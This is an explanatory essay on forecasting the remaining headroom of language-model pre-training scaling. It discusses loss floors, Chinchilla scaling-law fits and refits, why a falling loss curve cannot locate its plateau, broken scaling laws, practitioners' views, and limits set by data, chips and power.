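# How to forecast the remaining headroom of pre-training scaling when the limit is unknown

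## What pre-training scaling is, and what counts as its limit

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Developers train it in two broad stages. The first and largest, pre-training, adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it better predicts each next piece of a very large body of text and code. The result is the base model. Post-training is everything after that, such as fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, and it draws out and shapes what the base model can do.

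Pre-training scaling means running the first stage of a model's training with a larger network, more text or both, which takes more arithmetic. Developers call the amount of arithmetic training compute and measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP). Much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 came from a millionfold increase in pre-training, according to *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay from Oxford's AI governance group (AIGI). A developer who has gained from every increase so far will want to know how much improvement is left, and whether a run ten times the size of the last one would still be worth its price. The answer depends on how one measures improvement. The usual first measure is loss, the prediction error that pre-training reduces.

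### Loss and its floor

Models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) counted 1.4 tokens per word in their collection of web pages. At each position, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens.

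Suppose a text reads "on the kitchen floor", with one token per word, and the model gave the four words probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.25. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 0.22, 2.30 and 1.39. Their average is the loss, 1.15 nats per token (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms). Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here about 3.2, which is equivalent to guessing at random among 3.2 equally likely tokens. If a better model gave "kitchen" a probability of 0.2 and left the other probabilities unchanged, the loss would fall to 0.98 and the perplexity to 2.7.

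No model can bring the loss to zero, because writers are not fully predictable. If four continuations of a sentence are equally common, the best possible forecast gives each a probability of one quarter, and its expected loss at that point is ln 4, or about 1.39 nats. The average of this unavoidable loss over all text is the entropy of the text. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) formally treats entropy as a property of the data alone, to which a model's loss converges from above.

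A scaling curve's floor, written E, is the loss it approaches but never goes below. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) called this floor the irreducible loss and the current loss minus the floor the reducible loss. They interpret the floor as an estimate of the entropy of the text, and the reducible loss as an estimate of how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. This interpretation assumes, as they state, that an infinitely large network of this type with unlimited data would model the text exactly. If that assumption is wrong, the curve for that type of network levels off above the entropy, and a different design could still reach a lower loss.

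Losses reported by different laboratories are also hard to compare, because they depend on the test text and on how each developer splits text into tokens. A model with a loss of 1.9 from one laboratory may not predict text better than a model with a loss of 2.0 from another.

### The formulas

A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives the loss as a function of compute, model size or amount of data. The simplest version in use is

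L(C) = E + A / C^a

where C is the training compute, L(C) the loss that this compute buys, E the floor, A a constant that sets the size of the reducible loss, and a the exponent that sets how fast it shrinks.

Hestness and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, had already found regular curves of this family in several applications of deep learning. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) credits Kaplan and colleagues (2020) with the first systematic power law for language models, covering parameters, data and compute. They trained networks with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary, and found that loss fell in proportion to C^-0.050, where C is compute. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the whole loss by 0.89. Their formula had no floor, so taken literally it predicts that loss will keep falling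 towards zero. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend at the top of their range, but wrote that the trends must level off eventually because language has entropy. Later in 2020, Henighan and colleagues added a constant for this floor in images, video and mathematics. They could not get a meaningful estimate of it for language, even with data from the largest models of the day.

The version most people now cite comes from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted

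L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The second term is the penalty for a network of finite size, and the third is the penalty for a finite amount of text and number of training steps. A, B, α and β are fitted constants, and the published fit has E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. A training run takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so on a fixed compute budget, a larger network must be trained on less text.

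DeepMind tested the formula's trade-off between model size and data by training Chinchilla on the same compute budget as its earlier model, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the exponents to four decimal places, the formula gives Gopher a size penalty of 0.05 nats and a data penalty of 0.22 nats, compared with 0.09 and 0.14 for Chinchilla. It therefore predicts a lower loss for Chinchilla, which did beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

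The constants are less certain than the comparison. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the original optimiser had stopped too early. Their refit raises the floor from 1.69 to 1.82, but its value is still disputed.

### What a power law implies

The reducible loss, which is the loss minus the floor, forms a straight line when plotted against compute on logarithmic axes, so each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of it. If a developer splits each compute budget optimally between model size and data, the exponent on compute is αβ/(α+β). With the figures of Hoffmann and colleagues, the exponent is about 0.15, so each tenfold increase removes about 30 per cent of the reducible loss. With the refit, it removes about 34 per cent.

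Take an imaginary model with a floor of 1.69 and 0.20 nats of reducible loss:

| Compute | Reducible loss | Total loss | Gain from the last tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.200 | 1.890 | |
| 10× | 0.140 | 1.830 | 0.060 |
| 100× | 0.098 | 1.788 | 0.042 |
| 1,000× | 0.069 | 1.759 | 0.029 |

The gains shrink in every row even though the law holds perfectly throughout. Returns were already diminishing in the first small runs, so they don't indicate that a limit is near. The formula also has no kink, so a plateau, meaning a range where more pre-training brings little or nothing, has no natural starting point on this curve, and someone has to decide how small a gain counts as little.

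The straight line is also a limited guide to further scaling. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, classes the power law as a local empirical model, valid in the regime where it has been tested. Why the loss follows a power law is still an open question, so no theory guarantees that the trend will continue beyond that regime.

### Three kinds of headroom, three kinds of limit

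Headroom is the improvement still to be had from more pre-training. It can be measured as the reducible loss that remains. By that measure, the limit is where the loss curve flattens as it nears its floor. Hestness and colleagues sketched this part of the curve as an "irreducible error region", which they confirmed on toy problems but did not reach in any real application.

For language, the floor is still an extrapolation. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses a working value of 0.593 bits per byte of text, projected from the losses of publicly released models. The best model it measured, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Base, had a loss of 0.638. If the floor is 0.593, about 7 per cent of that loss is reducible. But the paper also tests its results with the floor set at 0.638, which would leave that model no headroom.

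Headroom can also mean the orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of compute and data that a developer can still obtain. The limit is then reached when chips, power, money or text run out or become too expensive, even though the scaling curve may still hold. A commenter in the forum thread *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* proposes saying, for practical purposes, that scaling laws fail once nobody can use them to make models better, so a law could fail in this sense while remaining accurate. In *First principles on AI scaling*, the blogger dynomight used the Hoffmann formula to estimate that halving Chinchilla's reducible loss, from 0.24 to 0.12, would have raised the cost of training from about $2.5 million to about $230 million. These prices are long out of date, but cheaper chips do not change the ratio of roughly ninety, which comes from the formula's exponent.

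A shortage of one input, such as text, can make the loss level off above its floor, E. On a chart of loss against compute, this plateau looks the same as the floor. If the supply of text stops at D tokens while the network keeps growing, the loss levels off at E + B/D^β. With Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, that is 0.14 nats above the floor, however much compute the developer adds. The remaining supply of data and compute is estimated separately.

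Capabilities, which are what customers pay for, can also reach a limit. The scaling-law researcher who writes as liujch1998 describes the usual relation between loss and accuracy on a task as an S-curve, in which accuracy stays low while loss is high, climbs quickly within a certain band of loss, and then saturates. Lower loss may therefore stop producing useful abilities because the model already does the task about as well as anyone can measure. Alternatively, the steep band may lie below the loss floor, where no amount of compute can reach it. This second limit is possible in principle, and *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* derives a 2026 version of it for firms that automate work, but liujch1998 reports that the band lay well above the floor on every task in their own research.

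Small gains in loss can also matter a lot if a task has many steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) show this with a short calculation in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. If a model gets each step right with probability p and any error ruins the task, it has a 50 per cent chance of finishing a task of ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. Raising accuracy from 99 to 99.9 per cent lengthens that task from 69 steps to 693, while the gain on a benchmark of single questions would be less than one percentage point. Real models do worse than the formula predicts because their accuracy drops as a task goes on, and it drops more once their context contains their own mistakes. When Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running sum from a supplied list, the best model in their main comparison fell below 50 per cent accuracy within 15 turns. Still, larger models lasted clearly longer than smaller ones, even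 where both got the first step right almost every time.

### When the limits come apart

Small images are simple enough for models to get close to the loss floor. Henighan and colleagues trained networks to predict web images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Beyond about ten million parameters, the loss began to flatten towards its fitted floor. When they fine-tuned the same networks to classify photographs, classification error kept falling as a power law well past that size. The networks therefore had nearly exhausted their headroom in loss, but not in what they could do after fine-tuning. Henighan and colleagues suggest either that much of the meaningful content of an image lies in the last few bits above the floor, or that pre-training protects the later classifier from overfitting. It is unknown whether language behaves the same way near its floor.

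More pre-training can make a model worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) followed OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, as its pre-training went from 2.3 to 3 trillion tokens. The base model kept improving on every task they tried. But after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, the 3-trillion-token version was 2 to 3 per cent worse than the 2.3-trillion-token version on several standard tests. I would not extend this result to the largest models, because 3 trillion tokens is more than a hundred times what Hoffmann and colleagues recommend for a model this size (roughly 20 tokens per parameter), and a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens.

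No one has yet observed the limit of pre-training for the largest language models, whichever definition of the limit is used. The problem is to work out how much we can still infer about how far away it is.

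## Why a falling loss curve does not show where it will level off

A developer whose loss still falls with each larger run knows that the limit lies beyond the largest run so far. It is tempting to read more into such a record. If loss has fallen smoothly over several orders of magnitude of compute, it seems that one could simply extend the curve to the place where it flattens. The argument against this has four steps:

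1. A developer's own evidence about the limit is a series of losses, and the latest one is still lower than the one before.
2. These losses rule out every limit that the runs have already passed. A model with a loss of 1.95 shows that the floor for its test text is not 2.0.
3. Limits well beyond the largest run all imply nearly the same losses over the range measured so far, so the measurements barely favour one of them over another.
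4. The developer's forecast of the limit is therefore whatever they believed before the runs, with the passed part cut off.

The last step is an application of Bayes' rule:

P(limit | results) ∝ P(results | limit) × P(limit)

P(limit) is the prior, the probability the forecaster gave to a limit before seeing the results. P(results | limit) is close to zero for limits already passed and roughly equal for all distant ones, so the results barely change the relative odds of the distant limits.

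Suppose one forecaster initially thinks the limit is equally likely to fall in any of the next ten orders of magnitude of compute. After four pass without a plateau, six remain, and her probability that the limit falls in the next one has risen from 10 per cent to about 17 per cent. Another forecaster thinks each order of magnitude has a 10 per cent chance of being the last, however many came before, so his probability stays at 10 per cent. Both have seen the same results, and their forecasts differ only because they started with different assumptions.

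Step 3 matters most to the argument. How closely the curves match depends on how noisy the runs are, how wide a range they cover and which formulas the forecaster considers.

### Two curves that fit the same results

Take two invented scaling laws, with compute C in arbitrary units:

Curve 1: L = 1.7 + C^-0.15

Curve 2: L = 1.5 + 1.2 × C^-0.1062

| Compute | Curve 1 | Curve 2 | Curve 2 relative to curve 1 |
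|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.700 | 2.700 | 0.0% |
| 10 | 2.408 | 2.440 | +1.3% |
| 100 | 2.201 | 2.236 | +1.6% |
| 1,000 | 2.055 | 2.076 | +1.0% |
| 10,000 | 1.951 | 1.951 | 0.0% |
| 100,000 | 1.878 | 1.853 | −1.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.826 | 1.777 | −2.7% |
| No limit on compute | 1.700 | 1.500 | −11.8% |

If the developer's largest run is at C = 10,000, the two curves agree at both ends of the record and differ by at most about 1.6 per cent in between. Yet the remaining reducible loss is 0.25 nats on curve 1 and 0.45 nats on curve 2. If we define a plateau as the point where a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than 0.02 nats, curve 1 reaches it after another 3.8 orders of magnitude of compute and curve 2 after another 6.5.

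One more run, ten times the size of the last, would probably not show which curve is right, because the curves are still only 1.3 per cent apart at that size. In a 2024 study of how to estimate scaling laws, Choshen and colleagues report differences in loss of up to 4 per cent from one run to another. A laboratory can average out some of this noise by making many runs, but a single result could easily land on the wrong curve.

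A curve with a floor of 1.5 can follow curve 1 more closely than curve 2 does if it doesn't have to meet curve 1 exactly at both ends. For example, the law 1.5 + 1.183 × C^-0.1088 stays within 0.9 per cent of curve 1 over the whole record. A law with no floor, 2.655 × C^-0.036, stays within 2.4 per cent. Kaplan and colleagues also used a law with no floor when they fitted real language models in 2020.

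### One data set, two floors

Real data have produced a similar disagreement, between the original fit of Hoffmann's formula, E + A/N^α + B/D^β, and the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues. The figures for the original fit are the more precise ones that Besiroglu and colleagues found in the source file of the paper:

| Constant | Original fit | Refit (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| E, the floor | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
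| A | 406.4 | 482.01 (124.58) |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 (1293.23) |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |

The original optimiser stopped too early because Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the errors of the individual runs instead of summing them. The same mistake made their results look far too certain. They gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that determines how model size should grow with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a range that narrow would require about 600,000 training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues also rounded β to 0.28, which by itself inflates the data term by about 13 per cent at a typical 100 billion tokens.

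Putting both sets of constants into the formula shows how little the fits differ where there were data. The first three rows below lie inside the range of the original runs, and Chinchilla lies outside it:

| Parameters and tokens | Loss, original fit | Loss, refit | Reducible loss, original fit | Reducible loss, refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million, 6 billion | 2.907 | 2.913 | 1.21 | 1.10 |
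| 1 billion, 20 billion | 2.531 | 2.530 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| 10 billion, 200 billion | 2.106 | 2.131 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| 70 billion, 1.4 trillion (Chinchilla) | 1.921 | 1.974 | 0.23 | 0.16 |

For a model with a billion parameters, the losses predicted by the original fit and the refit differ by less than a thousandth of a nat. For Chinchilla they differ by less than 3 per cent, but the refit leaves about 30 per cent less reducible loss.

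The refit matches the data clearly better than the original fit, and a statistical test rejects the original constants with great confidence. The several hundred runs therefore did contain real information about the floor, though it is rather coarse. A standard error of 0.03 gives a 95 per cent range of about 0.06 either side of 1.82. If we hold Chinchilla's predicted loss at 1.974, its reducible loss could be anywhere from about 0.10 to 0.22 nats. That range also assumes that the formula is right.

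The mistake was easier to catch in the advice on model size than in the floor, because Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated the best split between parameters and tokens in three ways. Two of them pointed to about 20 tokens per parameter, while the third, the faulty fit, implied about 70. Once corrected, it agrees with the other two. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbs the original analysis in various ways and also concludes that the advice on splitting compute is robust. That advice concerns models inside or near the range of the data, so it can be checked by training a few more, but there is no comparable second measurement of the floor.

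### Why nobody can look up the floor

If we knew the entropy of the text, we could fix E in advance and fit only the other constants. But every measurement of a text's entropy relies on a predictor, whose expected loss is the entropy plus a non-negative penalty for its wrong probabilities. A measured loss is therefore an upper bound on the entropy, and a better model lowers that bound. These measurements can't give a lower bound, because we can't observe how much of the loss is penalty.

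A model that cannot calculate π can only guess at a text made up of π's decimal digits. It has a one-in-ten chance of getting each digit right, so its loss is at best ln 10, or about 2.30 nats per digit. Larger models that also cannot calculate π would stay at 2.30, and a forecaster could reasonably mistake this for the entropy of the text. A model that can calculate π would bring the loss close to zero. Ordinary writing also contains passages that look arbitrary until a reader knows enough to predict them, such as the last line of a proof or the output of a program, and nobody knows how large a share they make up.

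Frontier developers do not know the floor either. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a shared measure of progress in a November 2026 post and listed an "unknown floor" among its drawbacks. He writes that OpenAI does not know the inherent entropy of its data, and that progress on perplexity will appear to slow as models approach it. He also predicts that smaller gains will then correspond to larger leaps in intelligence, but nobody has yet been able to test this for language models near their floor. His statement that OpenAI does not know the floor is better evidence than his prediction, because OpenAI has tracked perplexity for years and has as much reason as anyone to want to know where the floor is.

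A fitted floor also applies only to one data set. OpenAI's newest models have losses below 0.8 on its test set, less than half of either floor in the table above. OpenAI measures loss on its own internal code, which is not the text Hoffmann used, so these models have not gone below Hoffmann's floor. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, names the training regimen, along with the text and its tokens, as a reason scores differ between model families. Any floor that a developer extrapolates from such scores will differ for the same reasons.

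A floor fitted to one training recipe can also include loss that another recipe would avoid. Hoffmann and colleagues disagreed with Kaplan and colleagues about how to divide a larger compute budget between parameters and tokens. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Porian and colleagues traced the disagreement to three details: whether one counts the compute used by the network's last layer, how long the learning rate warms up, and whether one retunes the optimiser for each model size. These details changed what the fitted laws recommended, even though none of them is a property of language.

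### Breaks that earlier points do not reveal

So far, every curve has been a single power law with an unknown floor. Real curves sometimes change slope. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that joins several power laws smoothly:

y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × Π (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢ × fᵢ)

Here y is the measure of performance and x is the quantity that grows, such as compute. Π denotes the product of one factor for each break. The constant a is the value that y approaches as x grows without limit, b sets the height of the curve, and c₀ is its initial slope on logarithmic axes. For each break, dᵢ is its position, cᵢ is the change in slope, and fᵢ is the width of the transition, where a small fᵢ gives a sharp bend. With no breaks, the formula reduces to an ordinary power law with a floor.

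Now add a break to curve 1 at C = 1,000,000, after which the loss stops falling:

L = 1.7 + C^-0.15 × (1 + (C/1,000,000)^4)^0.0375

The slope after the break is exactly zero, so this curve never gets down to a. It levels off at 1.826 instead of 1.7, which means that only half of the apparent headroom at C = 10,000 exists. At C = 10,000, the curve differs from curve 1 by less than a billionth of a nat. Even at C = 100,000, one order of magnitude short of the break, the difference is less than a millionth of a nat. No instrument or number of repetitions would reveal the break in advance. A break to a steeper slope could be just as undetectable.

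Caballero and colleagues report that loss on text like the training data typically, though not always, falls as a plain power law, while scores on specific tasks are often harder to predict. They fitted their formula, which allows for breaks in the power law, and four older ones to smaller runs, then tested each on larger runs. Theirs extrapolated best on 69 per cent of the image-classification tasks and 75 per cent of the language tasks. But most of their charts show the region around a single break, so this result is weak evidence about breaks far beyond the data. They also note that with enough segments their formula can fit almost any smooth curve. Allowing for breaks gives a forecaster a more realistic estimate of the uncertainty but does not help locate the limit.

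*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) describes a common pattern in which performance stays near its starting value, then gradually begins to follow a power law. The simplest power-law formulas cannot represent this pattern because their curves have no inflection point. Someone who saw only the flat part might conclude that scaling does not improve performance.

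### Plateaus that a developer can remove

Even a curve that has flattened may not have reached its limit, because curves can flatten for reasons unrelated to the entropy of the text. The optimiser may be unable to lower the loss at the new size. Learning rates that suited small networks may be wrong for large ones, or signals may fade or explode as they pass through more layers. A programming error that barely affects a small model can seriously harm a large one. On a chart, all of these problems look like the approach to a floor, but an engineer who finds the cause can make the loss fall again.

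A single model can also stop improving while the method still works. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, said in a podcast discussion in September 2026 that a base model trained indefinitely saturates at some point, which is why developers eventually train a new one. A translated transcript appears in a Chinese article by 张, *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?"). RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves itself.

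A loss curve that is still falling shows that pre-training has not yet reached its limit. If the curve flattens, the current training recipe has stopped lowering the loss, but a different recipe might still lower it. The developer can test this only by changing the recipe and training again. Several failed attempts would be evidence of a real limit but not proof, since the next change might work.

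In the same discussion, Charlie O'Neill, who heads model training at the company Baseten, compared AI progress to Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. He said that the Moore's law line looked straight, but that keeping it straight took many separate inventions. In his account, pre-training met diminishing returns, then reinforcement learning added a new curve, and the two together look like one rising line. He thinks progress could run into an asymptote if the next such invention does not arrive. Under a power law, returns diminish from the start, so O'Neill's description does not by itself show that pre-training was near a limit. It does mean that a trend across several generations of models partly measures how often people have found new methods, which the constants fitted to any one recipe don't measure.

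### The ceiling of an S-curve

People who expect progress to slow often say that every exponential turns out to be an S-curve. The standard S-curve is the logistic function:

y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

In the logistic curve y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))), K is the ceiling, r the early growth rate, t the time and m the midpoint, where y is half of K. Long before the midpoint, the curve is almost the same as the exponential K × e^(r(t − m)). It falls below that exponential by exactly the fraction of the ceiling it has reached, so it is 1 per cent below at 1 per cent of its ceiling and 10 per cent below at 10 per cent.

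Two logistic curves with ceilings of 100 and 1,000 can closely follow the same exponential at first. When that exponential reaches 1, the curves are at 0.990 and 0.999, so a tenfold difference in the ceiling changes the data by only 0.9 per cent. When it reaches 10, the curves are at 9.1 and 9.9. A careful observer might be able to tell these apart, but a slightly different growth rate would hide part of the gap. Fitting a logistic curve to such early data gives an estimate of the ceiling, K, but small errors in the data can change that estimate enormously.

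The bend becomes easy to see near the midpoint, when half of the growth is already over. So the sceptic may well be right that a ceiling exists and still be unable to say when growth will slow. When the ceiling K is known beforehand, as with an accuracy score that cannot exceed 100 per cent, one can fix K and estimate only the timing. Pre-training loss cannot fall below zero, but its real floor, E, is somewhere above zero and unknown, so it cannot be fixed in the same way.

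### Would more precise runs settle the matter?

In the two-curve example, the laws differ by up to 1.6 per cent, so a developer who measured loss to a tenth of a per cent could pick the right one. This method has limits, which can be calculated.

Suppose that curve 1 is the truth, that the developer knows the loss follows a power law with a floor, and that the runs are spread evenly over the orders of magnitude starting at C = 1. Let each measured loss have an independent random error with a standard deviation of either 0.02 or 0.08 nats, about 1 or 4 per cent of a loss of 2. The table gives the approximate number of runs that would bring the standard error of the floor down to 0.05 nats:

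| Range of compute | Runs needed, 1% noise | Runs needed, 4% noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 orders of magnitude | 520 | 8,300 |
| 4 orders of magnitude | 35 | 560 |
| 6 orders of magnitude | 8 | 120 |

A standard error of 0.05 is enough to separate a floor of 1.7 from one of 1.5, but it gives only a rough estimate of headroom. If the reducible loss at C = 10,000 were estimated at 0.25 nats, the 95 per cent range would still be roughly 0.15 to 0.35. The standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs. To reduce it to 0.01 over four orders of magnitude with 1 per cent noise, the developer would need about 870 runs, twice as many as Hoffmann and colleagues made.

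Testing a wider range of scales helps far more than repeating runs, but it is also the most expensive option. Extending the range from four orders of magnitude to six requires a run a hundred times larger than the largest so far. A developer able to do that run can measure the loss over those two orders of magnitude instead of forecasting it.

The calculation also assumes that the developer has the right formula, which nobody has. More runs reduce random error but not the error from a wrong formula. *Skaling* (2026) compares several formulas on the same sets of training runs. On one set, Hoffmann's formula accounts for 99.5 per cent of the variation in loss and the paper's own formula for 99.8 per cent, but when the fits are extrapolated to larger models, the error of Hoffmann's formula is about three times that of the paper's. In the test of far extrapolation, the two errors are almost equal,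 while a variant of the Hoffmann fit that also accounts for 99.5 per cent of the variation has only a third of the error. These differences could not have been predicted from the quality of the fits.

A developer could calculate the floor from three perfectly measured runs if the power law were guaranteed to hold forever. There is no such guarantee, and the broken curve above matched curve 1 to nine decimal places. With better measurements, a developer can rule out nearby limits more confidently and forecast the next run more precisely, but any claim about a distant limit still depends on an assumption about how the curve behaves beyond the measured range.

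### What practitioners say

People who train large models often say that they see no limit. One example is the podcast episode *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, in which Dwarkesh Patel (2026) hosted Millidge, O'Neill and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines. The episode's subtitle is an unattributed quotation, "We're nowhere near the ceiling." The "ceiling" could mean a limit on loss, on capabilities or on the whole current method of building AI.

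The guests' reasons are more useful. In the transcript published by 张, Millidge says he would be surprised if progress levelled off before AI systems overtook human researchers, because the systems are already so close. This argument that the target is near would hold even if the limit lay just beyond it, so we can learn little from it about total headroom. O'Neill is less sure, for the reason he gave about missing inventions.

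Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kantrowitz in the interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the company has "line of sight to much better models coming this year". A company president can know this from test runs and from models still in training, so the claim deserves some weight, even though he has an interest in making it. He also said that OpenAI has definitively answered the question of how far text models can go, and that they will go all the way to AGI (artificial general intelligence), but no completed run can show that.

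When insiders say that no limit is in sight, their confidence is evidence against a limit at the largest scale reached so far. If a plateau had already begun there, they would probably know, and some of them would sound less cheerful. But they would see much the same falling curve whether the limit were two orders of magnitude away or ten, so they would have the same grounds for confidence in either case. Hearing from more insiders does not help much, because their curves all stop at around the same scale.

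Sceptics cannot show where the curve will level off either. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article about researchers who are leaving the current approach, finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. It describes the opposing view as a hunch that so crude a strategy could not create superintelligence. It quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that scaling language models will not by itself lead to human-level AI. His claim is about what such models can do, so a falling loss does not refute it. The lack of evidence for an early stop is what we would expect whether the limit is moderately or very distant.

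Schulman gives a reason to be modest about expert intuition. He recalls in the transcript that in the early days of OpenAI there was a feeling that minimising next-token loss would never lead to intelligence. The argument was that the important parts of a text account for so little of the loss that noise would drown them out. It was a reasonable argument from capable people, and they learned that it was wrong by training the models.

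## Limits set by data, chips and power

A forecaster can also estimate headroom from the inputs a larger run would need, without using the loss curve. Training takes text, chips, electricity, time and money. For each input, the forecaster estimates how much a single developer could obtain by a given year and the largest run that amount would support. The smallest of these runs is the limit. This method measures headroom in compute, regardless of how the loss changes.

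Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) is a detailed count of this kind. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated the largest run that each input would allow by 2030 (2e29 is shorthand for 2 × 10^29):

| Input | Largest run in 2030, FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 1e28 to 3e29 |
| Power across several US sites | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chips | 1e29 to 5e30 |
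| Data, including images and video | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Delays in communication between chips | 3e30 to 1e32 |

Taking these limits together, the study concluded that a training run of about 2e29 FLOP, some 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030. It projected that power would run short first and chips second.

### The largest runs so far

The distance to any of these limits depends on how much training compute developers use now, which the leading ones do not publish. The largest run with a published estimate is xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at about 5e26 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* labels many of its entries "speculative". For example, it lists Claude Opus 4 at 1.5e26 FLOP, with a probable range of 5e25 to 2e26.

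Newer models have probably been trained with more compute than Grok 4. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, estimates in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026) that the largest pre-training runs behind 2026 models used 1.3e27 FLOP. He assumes that 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each performing up to 2e15 operations per second at 8-bit precision, ran for three months at 40 per cent of full speed. In late 2025, however, Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer (*Where have the really big AI models gone?*) that he did not expect a pre-training run of 1e27 FLOP before 2027. He reasoned that such a run needs at least 200,000 chips, and that OpenAI, which had about 500,000 at the start of 2025, also needed them for customers and experiments. The starting point is therefore uncertain by a factor of two or three, which is small compared with the ranges in the table.

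### From a stock of text to a limit on compute

For N parameters and D tokens, training compute is about 6 × N × D. At Hoffmann's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, N is D/20, and so

C = 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 × D²

A stock of 300 trillion tokens supports a training run of 0.3 × (3e14)², or 2.7e28 FLOP, which is 54 times the estimate for Grok 4. If a model can use each token four times at nearly full value, the stock works like 1,200 trillion tokens and the limit rises sixteenfold, to 4.3e29 FLOP.

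Because the formula squares the token stock, an error in the stock estimate produces a larger error in compute. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens after duplicates are removed. The figure falls to 100 trillion when only existing collections such as Common Crawl are counted, and rises to 3,000 trillion when private text is included. The formula gives runs of 3e27 FLOP for 100 trillion tokens, 7.5e28 for 500 trillion and 2.7e30 for 3,000 trillion, so a thirtyfold range in tokens becomes a 900-fold range in compute. For the indexed web alone, Epoch AI cites a high-end estimate of 2,000 trillion tokens from Villalobos and colleagues (2024). Nesov assumes only 200 trillion unique tokens, of which perhaps half are text.

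The ratio of tokens to parameters matters as well. Many recent models are sparse, meaning that they use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Nesov starts from Meta's report on Llama 3, which found about 40 tokens per parameter to be best for an ordinary, dense model. He then uses a 2025 study of sparse models to estimate that the best ratio is three times higher when one parameter in eight is active, and six times higher when one in thirty is. With r tokens per active parameter, the formula becomes C = 6D²/r, and 300 trillion tokens give these limits:

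| Type of model | Tokens per active parameter | Limit, each token used once | Limit, each token used four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, Hoffmann's ratio | 20 | 2.7e28 | 4.3e29 |
| Dense, Llama 3 ratio | 40 | 1.4e28 | 2.2e29 |
| Sparse, 1 in 8 active | 120 | 4.5e27 | 7.2e28 |
| Sparse, 1 in 30 active | 240 | 2.3e27 | 3.6e28 |

The 2.3e27 limit in the bottom row is less than twice Nesov's estimate for 2026, but it is less restrictive than it looks because sparse models get more out of each operation. By Nesov's reading of the same study, the gain is threefold at one in eight and sixfold at one in thirty, which exactly offsets the higher ratios. When training compute is multiplied by this gain to give effective compute, the limit for both sparse models is 1.4e28, the same as for the Llama 3 ratio.

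Nobody has measured the best ratio at the scale of the largest runs. A commenter under Nesov's post cites a scaling law called Farseer, in which the ratio rises with compute, so text would run out sooner. Nesov expects the ratio to stay roughly stable, and notes that Farseer is based on experiments using up to 3e21 FLOP.

### Getting more out of the data

The fourfold reuse in the conversion is based on experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues (2023). Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) reports that repeating a text collection up to about five times was hardly worse than having five times as much new text, and that up to 15 repetitions still helped somewhat. Those collections held less than a trillion tokens. One commenter suspects that much larger collections already repeat the same facts in different words, which would make literal repetition lose its value sooner. Nesov replies that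 good text can bear more repetition than bad text, citing one of the experiments, in which a model trained twice on the half of a collection most similar to Wikipedia was better than one trained once on the whole collection.

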